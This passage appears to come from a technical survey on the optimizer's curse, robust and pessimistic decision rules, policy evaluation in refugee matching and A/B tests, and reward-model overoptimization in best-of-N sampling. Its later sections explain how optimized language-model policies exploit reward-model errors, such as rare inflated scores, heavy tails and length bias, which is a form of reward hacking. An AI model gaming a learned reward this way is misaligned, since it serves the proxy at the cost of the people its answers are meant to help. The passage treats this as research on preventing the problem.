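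In the project example, this version of DRO chooses a scale of approximately r̄/(1 + δs²). If data are unlimited, μ = 1, the standard deviation is 1 and δ = 0.1, the scale drops from 1 to 0.91. The variance of the payoff falls by 17% and its mean by only 0.8%.

Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern when they resampled real data. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, δ = 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. In a portfolio of ten assets with only 50 months of returns, every positive δ lowered the average utility, but δ = 3 lowered it by only 0.07% while reducing the variance by 42%. The usual 90% to 99% confidence sets led to very conservative portfolios.

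Researchers disagree about whether lower variance is worth having. Lam argues that the payoff function should already reflect any dislike of risk, and that the variance of single outcomes matters little when someone applies a decision many times. A chatbot that answers millions of prompts seems to be such a case, unless a few terrible answers do disproportionate harm, in which case the reward should reflect that harm directly.

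The ρ term can make robustness raise the mean when data are limited. With μ = 1, a standard deviation of 1 and returns of skewness γ, the average regret in the project example is approximately

½ × (1/n − 2δ(1 + γ)/n + δ²)

With 100 observations, δ = 0.01 lowers the average regret by 1% if returns are symmetric (γ = 0) but raises it by 3% if γ = −2. Negative skewness means returns are occasionally very low. A sample with more of these low returns than usual has a mean that is too low and a variance that is too high, so penalizing the variance pushes the decision further in the wrong direction.

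A *negative* δ works better in that case. With δ = −0.01, the average regret is 1% lower than for the nominal choice. A negative δ describes an optimistic model, in which an imaginary helper, not an adversary, changes the distribution to raise the expected reward. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) proves that either a robust or an optimistic model has a higher average reward on new data than the nominal choice (also called sample average approximation, or SAA). The proof assumes smooth, strictly concave payoffs, no constraints, and some fairly mild further conditions.

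This is consistent with Lam's theorem because the advantage disappears as data accumulate. In the symmetric example, the best δ lowers the average regret by 1% with 100 observations, but by only 0.01% with 10,000. Gotoh and colleagues warn that an optimistic choice is always more sensitive to errors in the distribution than the nominal one, and that limited data may make it hard to find a δ that helps. An analyst who can't tell the sign of ρ doesn't know whether to be robust or optimistic.

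### Unequal data: pessimism against optimism

All these results assume that the same observations are used to evaluate every option. When some options have far more data than others, the choice of rule matters much more.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a learner who has to pick one of several options from a fixed record of past rewards and can't collect more. Option i has nᵢ observations. The rules they compare score each option by

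average observed reward + α/√nᵢ

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, which is DRO with a separate divergence radius for each option. Setting α to zero gives the nominal choice, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule.

Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule are *minimax optimal*, up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too large in either direction. This means that their worst regret over all possible true values is about as low as any rule can guarantee. It is proportional to one over the square root of the smallest nᵢ. An option observed only once might be the best or the worst, so choosing it and avoiding it can both lead to large regret.

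A variation on the example of one safe option and ten noisy ones shows how much the rules differ in particular situations. The safe option is worth 1 for certain, and the noisy options all have the same true value, either 0 or 2. Their estimates have independent noise with standard deviation 1. The table gives the average regret.

| Rule | Noisy options worth 0 | Noisy options worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
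| Optimistic: add 2.57 to noisy estimates | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nominal | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Pessimistic: subtract 2.57 from noisy estimates | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Highest posterior mean, if 0 and 2 are equally likely | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Each of the first three rules does badly in at least one case, and their worst-case regrets are similar. The pessimistic rule has lower average regret than the nominal rule if the probability that the noisy options are worthless is above about 40%.

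Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is nearly the best in every situation. Suppose two options have 100 observations each, with a standard deviation of 1, and one option is better by 0.3. The nominal rule errs 1.7% of the time, whichever option is better. A rule that picks option 1 unless option 2 leads by more than 0.2 errs 0.02% of the time when option 1 is better, but 24% of the time when option 2 is better. A rule with the opposite bias has these two error rates swapped. No single rule can come close to the better of these two biased rules in both situations, and the shortfall grows without bound as data accumulate.

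Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect pessimism to help more often than optimism. Their bound on the pessimistic rule's regret is low whenever at least one good option has plenty of data. For the optimistic rule, the bound is low when some good option exists and every worse option has plenty of data, which is a much stricter condition. In their example, a random half of the options have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Pessimism then has the better bound at least half the time with two options and, by their formula, at least 99.6% of the time with ten. In their simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism had the lowest regret also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

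### Coverage of the best option

The case for pessimism rests on a short argument, which Xiao and colleagues describe as folklore. Suppose each estimate eᵢ is within kᵢ of the true value vᵢ. Let b be the best option and let c be the option with the highest pessimistic score, eᵢ − kᵢ. Then

v_b − v_c ≤ v_b − (e_c − k_c) ≤ v_b − (e_b − k_b) ≤ 2k_b

The first step holds because c is worth at least its pessimistic score, and the second because c has the highest such score. The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of error for the *best* option, however large the margins for the others are. For the nominal choice, the same assumptions guarantee only that the regret is at most k_b + k_c, where c is now the nominal choice and can be the option with the least data. If the best option has a margin of 0.03 and some other option has a margin of 3, the guaranteed bound is 0.06 for the pessimistic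 choice but can be 3.03 for the nominal one.

This suggests judging regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, even knowing which option is best. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism is nearly optimal by this weighted criterion: the ratio of its regret to this difficulty is at most proportional to √(ln n), where n is the total number of observations. For the nominal and optimistic rules, the ratio can exceed this by any factor. The criterion puts the most weight on problems in which the data are informative about the best option, which are exactly the problems in which pessimism does well.

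Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from recorded data alone, reached similar conclusions. Xiao and colleagues report that Jin, Yang and Wang proved pessimism minimax optimal when each problem is weighted by the variance that the optimal policy induces. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of how often the best policy makes a choice to how often that choice appears in the data. When the policy picks one option from a list, the best option has N/C of the N observations, so the argument above gives a regret of order √(C/N), up to logarithms. The data need to cover only one good policy. If they cover none, pessimism only steers the learner toward a mediocre policy that the data do cover.

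### Why the chi-squared divergence measures coverage

A language model spreads its probability over many answers, so we need the margin of error for a policy. Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward of answer y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the reference policy π₀. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of any policy π satisfies

|Σ π(y) e(y)| ≤ ε × √(Σ π(y)²/π₀(y)) = ε × √(1 + χ²(π, π₀))

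where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This bound holds for all policies at once, including one that the developer chose because of the errors. If we subtract it from each policy's estimated value and choose the policy with the highest result, the argument for single options carries over. The regret is at most 2ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is now the divergence of the *best* policy from the reference policy.

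Huang and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, trains the policy directly on human comparisons, with a penalty that combines the chi-squared and KL divergences.

The strange answer from the discussion of the KL penalty shows why the KL divergence is not enough. The reference policy gives this answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it 4 although it is worth 0. If all other scores are correct, ε is only 0.004, so the reward model looks excellent on ordinary answers. For a policy that always gives the strange answer, the KL divergence is 13.8, which seems moderate. But 1 + χ² is a million, so the error bound is 0.004 × √1,000,000 = 4, which equals the real error.

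A chi-squared penalty keeps the strange answer rare even at λ = 0.1, where the KL penalty did not. The penalty is λ times the chi-squared divergence. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by (score − t)/(2λ), or by zero if this is negative, where t makes the probabilities sum to one. For λ = 0.1 and ordinary answers that score 1, t is 0.8. The strange answer becomes 16 times as likely, which raises its probability to 16 in a million.

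The guarantee depends on a correct value for ε. Developers can estimate ε from new answers by the reference policy, but a bias that the raters share will make the estimate too low.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that this pessimism is unnecessary. The proof that shrinkage makes the choice no worse on average than the nominal one also applies when the comparison is with any other rule, so picking the option with the highest posterior mean, rather than the highest raw estimate, minimizes average regret. Any further pessimism either leaves the choice unchanged or lowers the expected reward by the difference between the two options' posterior means.

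This argument requires no assumption about coverage, since an option without data can be scored by its prior mean or by using data on similar options. The last row of the table of rules shows how much it can help to use information about similar options. An analyst who knows that the ten noisy options share one value can average their estimates, and then chooses wrongly less than 0.1% of the time. A rule that scores each option separately doesn't use this information, whether or not the rule is pessimistic.

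*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) applies the same idea to systems such as online recommenders, which may have millions of possible actions. The method gives related actions a shared prior, so data on one action improve the estimates for others. Aouali proves that regret, averaged over the prior, then shrinks as 1/√n, even if the recorded data do not include every action.

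Both results depend on the prior. Suppose an ordinary answer is worth exactly 1, and a strange one scores 4 with noise of standard deviation 3. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the strange answer has a posterior mean of 0.4, so the analyst picks the ordinary one. If the prior standard deviation is 2, the posterior mean is 1.23 and the analyst picks the strange one. An analyst who instead subtracts 1.64 standard deviations of noise from the score picks the ordinary answer without using a prior. Pessimism is useful here as a substitute for a prior belief that strange answers are usually bad, so an analyst who already holds that belief and can state it accurately gains nothing from also being pessimistic.

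### How the results fit together

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different criteria and assume different kinds of data.

| Result | Criterion | Data | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam | Whole distribution of regret, to first order | Many observations from the true distribution | Nominal |
| Gotoh and colleagues | Average reward on new data | Limited observations from the true distribution | Slightly robust or slightly optimistic |
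| Xiao and colleagues, minimax | Worst regret over all possible true values | Any; the option with the least data sets the limit | No clear favourite |
| Xiao and colleagues, weighted | Regret relative to the difficulty of estimating the best value | Any; the guarantee is strong if the best option has plenty of data | Pessimistic |
| Huang and colleagues | Regret compared with a policy that the data cover | Reference policy gives good answers often enough | Pessimistic, by chi-squared divergence |
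| Bayesian argument | Regret averaged over the prior | Any | Highest posterior mean |

Lam's theorem is most relevant when a developer adjusts a few settings and tests each one on plenty of fresh data. DRO is unlikely to improve the choice in that case. Optimizing a policy against a learned reward is closer to the problem that Huang and colleagues consider, because the reference policy gives some answers often and others almost never, and few people could write down a trustworthy prior over all possible text.

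How much pessimism can help also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as under the reference policy, so 1 + χ² is at most n. With 16 samples, the error in the policy's estimated value is therefore at most 4ε. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and in the example of the strange answer the error reaches 1,000ε.

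## Simulations and field experiments with known outcomes

Simulations and field experiments test DRO and its alternatives more directly than theorems do, because researchers know every option's true value in a simulation and can measure the chosen option again in a field experiment.

### A two-asset portfolio

Portfolio choice is a common test case for DRO, and we can solve a small version exactly. Suppose an investor divides money between two assets and cares only about the average return. The true mean return is 1 for asset 1 and 0 for asset 2. The investor estimates each mean with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1.

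Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that DRO with a Wasserstein ball reduces to a linear program for payoffs like these, if we measure the distance between two outcomes by adding up the changes in each asset's return. With estimates r₁ and r₂ and portfolio weights w₁ and w₂, the worst-case return at radius ε is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ − ε × max(w₁, w₂)

because the adversary does the most damage by lowering the return of the larger holding. The best portfolio therefore puts everything in the leading asset if it leads by more than ε, and otherwise splits the money evenly.

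| Radius ε | Average promised return | Average true return | How often the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 70% |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.61 | 91% |
| 3 | −0.97 | 0.54 | 98% |

With a radius of 0.5, the predicted return is almost exactly right on average, and the investor's true return falls very little. For the true return to be at least as high as predicted nine times out of ten, the radius must be about four times as large. That larger radius lowers the true return by 0.15 and makes the predicted return a full point too low on average. DRO never raises the true return here, because the two estimates are equally noisy and an even split makes no use of which one is higher.

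In the portfolio test by Iyengar and colleagues, the radius that gave the best decisions was again too small for a reliable guarantee.

### Policies judged by the model that chose them

Many applied studies learn a *policy*, a rule that assigns each person a treatment based on their characteristics. The value of a new policy is hard to check because historical data record outcomes only for the treatments people received, and the new policy would often have chosen different ones.

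In *model-based evaluation*, the analyst uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. The main alternative is *inverse probability weighting* (IPW), which uses only real outcomes. Suppose people were randomly assigned to ten towns with equal probability. About a tenth of them will have gone to the town that the new policy recommends for them, and IPW gives each of them a weight of ten. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the original probabilities and tests the policy on people whose data were not used to choose it.

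Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed how researchers evaluate such policies. They searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimate a model, use it to optimize a decision and report the improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, which they read in full. Of the 55 papers that qualified, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it.

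The most common justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Another 19 pointed to the stability of their results, for example across subsamples of the data. Nine papers gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimization.

Only five of the 53 papers tried to correct the bias, and three of them used robust optimization. These three evaluated the policy with model parameters that an adversary picked from a ball around the estimates. Bastani and colleagues object that this relies on the model having the right form.

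### Errors that sample splitting does not remove

An example by Bastani and colleagues shows what can happen when a model has the wrong functional form. Suppose the effect of a dose t rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin. The best fit is 0.995t, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.058. The line is highest at t = 1, so the analyst picks that dose, expecting an effect of 0.995, and gets 0.

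Sample splitting doesn't help, because a line fitted to the other half of the data is the same line. The regret is 1, slightly more than the optimism of 0.995. With unbiased estimates, average regret could not exceed average optimism, but these estimates are biased.

We can add the kind of adversary that the three robust papers used. If the adversary can lower the slope by up to r, each dose scores (0.995 − r)t in the worst case. The highest score is still at t = 1 for any r below 0.995. The score at the chosen dose stops overstating the true outcome only when r reaches 0.995, but then every dose scores zero and the rule can't choose between them. Robustness to errors in the slope doesn't help here because the slope is not the source of the error.

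The chi-squared penalty for poor coverage, ε√(1 + χ²), works much better. Here ε is the model's error of 0.058, and the reference policy is the uniform choice of doses in the data. A policy that always picks t = 1 gets an infinite penalty. Among policies that pick a dose at random between some lower limit and 1, the best has a lower limit of 0.85, with a penalized score of 0.77 and a true value of 0.90. The analyst can apply this correction knowing only the average error and where the data lie, without knowing the curve's real shape.

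A more flexible model could fit the curve, but flexible models need *regularization*, a penalty on complexity that stops them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can itself create optimism, even when the model has the right form.

In this second example, a person with characteristic x has an average outcome of bx in either of two towns, A and B. The model has one weight for x that applies in both towns and another that applies only in B. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data determine little more than the sum of the two weights, which is b. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, splits b evenly between them.

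The predictions for town B are then right, but for town A the model predicts bx/2 instead of bx. The learned policy sends everyone with a negative x to town A, where the model predicts outcomes only half as bad. If b is 1 and x has a standard normal distribution, the predicted average improvement from this policy is 0.20, but the actual improvement is zero.

A second model trained on fresh data splits b the same way, so it also predicts the gain that doesn't exist. Bastani and colleagues prove that if the share of people in town A shrinks as the data grow, the model's prediction error can shrink to zero while the optimism remains. With a fixed share, the optimism would eventually disappear.

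In the second example, robust regression would predict the same nonexistent gain as ridge regression. It penalizes large weights, and with ordinary Euclidean distance between inputs, that penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. DRO would help here only if applied to the policy's value, with a larger margin for sending people to a town that the data barely cover.

### A simulation in which no policy can help

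Bastani and colleagues used refugee matching as a realistic test. Resettlement agencies place refugees in towns with limited capacity, and researchers have proposed using predicted employment to decide who goes where. Published model-based estimates of the resulting increase in employment range from 22% to 75%.

The simulation imitated the American setting, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training the model and 1,000 new refugees to place. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal factor and a location factor, so every placement that fills the same slots gives the same expected employment. For example, suppose two refugees have personal factors of 0.2 and 0.6, and two towns have location factors of 0.1 and 0.5. One placement gives chances of 0.15 and 0.55 and the other gives 0.35 and 0.35, for a total of 0.70 either way.

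Model-based evaluation nevertheless showed false gains of around 60% when Bastani and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The 2018 study that introduced this kind of matching used the same method. A lasso regression and a type of random forest produced smaller false gains.

Testing the policy with models trained on resampled versions of the data did not eliminate the bias. The lasso's bias stayed as large as before, and the boosted trees' bias shrank but remained large. The random forests lost most of their bias but still had sizable errors in other versions of the simulation.

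IPW was right on average but too noisy to be useful. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 test refugees would have gone to the recommended location by chance. At an employment rate of 34%, the standard error of an average over 23 people is about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data", meaning that there are enough observations to train a convincing model but too few to check the policy without one.

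The simulation shows that model-based evaluation could have produced the published estimates of gains even if matching had no effect. As Bastani and colleagues themselves point out, this does not establish that real refugee matching fails.

### The reply from real refugee data

The 2018 study's team saw this criticism before publication and responded with model-free estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used data from an American resettlement agency whose past placements were close to random. They applied IPW and an augmented version, AIPW, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors for refugees who happened to go to the recommended location. AIPW is still unbiased if the model is wrong, provided the placement probabilities are right.

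The table gives the estimated gain in employment, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The employment rate without matching was about 34%.

| Data and placement rule | Model-based | IPW | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and placements of the 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| All placements in 2016, optimized together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
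| All placements in 2016, optimized one by one | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

The model-based estimates are not consistently higher than the others, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive the original results. Nearly all the variants they tried gave a gain of several points, which is fairly good evidence that the large effect of matching is real. The evidence that the model-based estimates contain no optimism is much weaker. In the first row, the AIPW interval is compatible with both the model-based estimate and no gain at all. The variants also reuse many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be.

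Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization protected their estimates from optimism. It pulls their models' predictions toward the average, which may have made the models underestimate how much a good match helps. In the example with towns A and B, regularization had the opposite effect because it created a difference between two identical towns. Regularization can therefore cause pessimism by hiding real differences or optimism by creating false ones.

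### A randomized trial of refugee matching

A Swiss trial gives a stronger test because it measured outcomes for refugees whom an algorithm had actually placed. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family, between January 2020 and June 2023.

For a random half of the cases, the algorithm recommended the canton that was best for total predicted employment. For the other half, the system drew a canton at random from the available places. Both groups had the same quotas, so the algorithm could not do better by sending more people to cantons with better job markets. Placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations without knowing which kind they saw.

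Over three years, the algorithm's recommendations raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%. The nominal choice, which simply maximizes predicted employment, therefore improved outcomes compared with random placement.

The original Swiss estimate, from a model-based test on past data, was that employment in the third year would rise by 11 points. The closest figure in the trial is 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5). Optimism does not explain the whole gap, because the algorithm in the trial also had to keep nationalities balanced across cantons, place cases one by one as they arrived, and work with fewer facts about each refugee.

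Bansak and colleagues also compare the trial's results with the gain the model predicted for the placements actually made. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the predicted gain was 3.0 points and the measured gain was 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7). These figures show no sign of optimism, though the interval is wide enough that the prediction could be almost three times the true gain.

For cases placed in 2020 and 2021, the model again predicted a gain, but the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the job market the model had learned from. An ambiguity set that covered only sampling error in the older data would have been too small to prevent this disappointment. A larger set might have covered the change, but the analyst would have had to guess before 2020 how much the job market could shift.

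### Shrinkage on an online platform

Online companies can check their estimates more easily. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. It then often launches the version that looks best. Its estimate of the benefit is too high on average, because choosing the best result favors versions that looked better by chance. If the company repeats the test with new users, it gets an unbiased estimate to compare with the first.

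Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, did this with 167 experiments at Meta. They compared uncorrected estimates with two kinds of shrinkage toward zero. *Global* shrinkage uses one normal prior for all experiments, with a variance τ that they estimate from past experiments. *Hybrid* shrinkage replaces τ with a separate prior variance for each experiment:

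(e² + τ) / 4

where e is the experiment's own estimate. A large estimate thus widens its own prior and keeps more of its value. The table shows the effect when τ and the noise variance are both 1.

| Estimate | After global shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.41 |

The average absolute difference between the first estimate and the repeated result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 without correction, 1.121 with global shrinkage and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage reduced the error by 21%. The real proportional improvement is probably larger, because the repeated results also contain noise, which no correction of the first estimate can remove.

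Shrinkage did not improve the intervals. In an earlier version under the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that 90% intervals succeeded 92% of the time without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. Both versions test forecast accuracy, not whether shrinkage would have led Meta to launch better products.

Simulations by Mudd and colleagues show why they wanted a more flexible correction than global shrinkage. Global shrinkage can be less accurate than no correction when very large effects are much more common than the prior assumes. It also shrinks too much when a company selects on two correlated measures, such as clicks and revenue, but corrects the estimate for only one of them.

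Hybrid shrinkage is reasonable for A/B tests because randomization keeps the noise close to normal, so a very large estimate is likely to reflect a real effect. The same formula could do harm with a reward model, because it would leave an extremely high score for a strange answer almost unchanged.

### Better forecasts and better choices

Berman and colleagues compared correction methods by simulation, using an exact relation between optimism and regret. In every experiment,

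optimism = regret + (estimate for the chosen option − true value of the best option)

A single forecast therefore cannot be right for both the chosen option and the best one unless they are equally good, so managers have to decide which option's value they want to know.

Berman and colleagues fitted one of their simulations to data from Optimizely, an A/B testing platform. A typical page converted 63.3% of its visitors, 82% of the new versions had no effect, and the effects of the others had a standard deviation of 8.15 percentage points. Each experiment divided 5,700 visitors equally between two to ten versions. With ten versions, the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so if none of the versions differed, the highest estimate would exceed the true conversion rate by about 3 points. With two versions, this optimism would be about half a point.

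No method was best on every measure. With few versions, *cross-fitting*, which chooses a winner on each half of the data, measures it on the other half and averages the two results, had the least bias. Shrinkage had the lowest squared error with few versions, but corrections that resample the data did better on this measure as the number of versions grew. The uncorrected choice had the lowest regret throughout.

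Their formulas also show that sample splitting can more than double the average regret. Suppose two versions differ by half a standard deviation of the individual outcomes, and 20 people see each version. The average regret is 0.028 standard deviations when choosing with all the data and 0.066 when choosing with half.

### From randomized experiments to reward models

None of these field studies used DRO to make its choices, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a robust choice would have done better. The Swiss trial tested a nominal choice against random placement, and the Meta study tested shrinkage. The experiments on A/B tests also favour the uncorrected choice by design, because their options have similar amounts of data, which is when a correction helps least.

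Randomization makes an experiment's estimate for each option unbiased before selection. The noise in that estimate can be measured from the data, and adding users shrinks the error toward zero. Reward models lack this advantage. A reward model's error on a particular answer can be the same however often one runs the model, and training a second reward model on comparisons from the same raters may reproduce it, as a second model did in the examples by Bastani and colleagues.

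Developers could use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the optimized policy's average human rating from ratings of the reference policy's answers. Each rating is weighted by the optimized policy's probability of giving that answer divided by the reference policy's. The weights stay modest for best-of-n sampling, but they can be very large after reinforcement learning, and the estimate then depends on answers that nobody has rated.

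A simpler method is to draw fresh answers from the optimized policy and ask people to rate them. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 4, averaging 1,000 of them estimates the policy's average rating with a standard error of 0.13. This estimate avoids the reward model's errors but keeps any bias the raters share. If the developer rates many policies this way and releases the one with the highest average, the optimizer's curse returns, but in the mild form that shrinkage can handle.

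## Experiments on picking the best of many sampled answers

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It doesn't change the policy, and N is its only setting, so it shows the optimizer's curse with the fewest other effects mixed in.

### Normal errors

Suppose the true values of the answers follow N(0,1), and each score is the true value plus an independent error that also follows N(0,1). Let m be the average of the highest of N independent standard normal draws. The scores have variance 2, so the highest score averages √2 × m. The answer with that score has an average true value of half that, or m/√2, while the best of the N answers has a true value of m on average.

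| N | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Optimism | Best true value among the N | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Drawing more answers always increases the winner's true value, even though optimism and regret also grow with N. As in the earlier calculations with equal noise, neither shrinkage nor a fixed margin would change the winner.

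If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Let d be the square root of this divergence. In the normal model, the winner's true value is slightly below d and its score is slightly below 2d, so both grow almost linearly with d.

### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues found a curve instead. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer to which it gave the higher score. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-N, the gold reward closely followed

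gold reward = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d.

The normal model corresponds to β = 0. When β is positive, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or N of about 150, and the gain disappears at a divergence of 16, or N of about 24 million. Best-of-N loses its gains slowly because each further increase in d requires many more samples.

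Larger proxy models had a lower β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

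Because a gold model replaces human judges, these experiments leave out any gap between what people mark as better and what they really want.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and N up to 8,192. For each amount of training data, they found the N with the highest gold reward. For their smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M and 80.3% for a line in √M. The experiment therefore hardly distinguishes the first two formulas. When they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better for that proxy.

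Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence that grows like the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so for best-of-N, N should grow roughly in proportion to that number. The theory doesn't give the exact constant, and they located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

### Rare, large errors

A simple change to the normal model makes the true value fall. Suppose every score is right, except that one answer in a thousand gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality.

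| N | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 7.69 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 11.50 | 1.50 |

At N = 100, the sample usually contains no inflated answer, and the best answer wins. At N = 1,000, it usually contains at least one, which wins whether or not it is good, so the true value falls. This happens even though the root-mean-square error of these scores is only 0.32, compared with 1 in the normal model. The true value eventually recovers because a very large sample contains many inflated answers, and the best of those wins.

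In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors from which there is no recovery. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

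The proof constructs such a policy by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds at least about a point to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the probability of a score above 10,000 to one in 10,000 also adds at least about a point, but the divergence is only 0.002. Raising the threshold further makes the KL penalty negligible for the same gain. Almost all the policy's answers are the same as before, so its average true value barely changes unless true values are also heavy-tailed.

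With a standard normal score, giving scores above 100 a probability of one in a hundred raises the mean by about one point but requires a KL divergence of about 50. Shifting the whole distribution up by one point requires a divergence of 0.5, the smallest possible for that gain. A KL penalty therefore restrains a policy from exploiting light-tailed errors but may not restrain it from exploiting heavy-tailed ones.

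Selecting answers by score can fail in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only answers that score above a threshold, assuming that errors in the scores are independent of the answers' true values. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the kept answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The average instead grows without bound if the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit.

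These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, though Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a reward to bound it can distort rewards whose extremes matter, such as trading profits. In best-of-N, compressing the scores with an increasing function doesn't change which answer is picked, because the ranking stays the same.

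Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that gave the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as picking the best of 1.7 million answers. This is good evidence against easily exploited heavy tails in that model, although such a search can miss rarer errors.

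### Errors that depend on quality

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think errors depend on quality, in that whatever makes a proxy overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse. Long, repetitive answers would be an example.

Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true values follow N(0,1), and the reward model scores answers worth less than −1 or more than 1 exactly. For mediocre answers in between, it makes normal errors with standard deviation 2. Answers that score above 1 are worth 0.74 on average, but those that score above 6 are worth only 0.41. A score above 6 almost always means a mediocre answer with a large error, since only about one answer in a billion is really worth that much. (As the threshold rises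 further, the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors.)

Poor coverage makes such errors hard to find. In a test set of 1,000 reference answers, only one belongs to the top thousandth by score, yet the answer selected by best-of-1,000 comes from the top thousandth 63% of the time. The test set can therefore show that the reward model is accurate on average while providing almost no evidence about the answers that will be selected.

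### Ensembles of reward models

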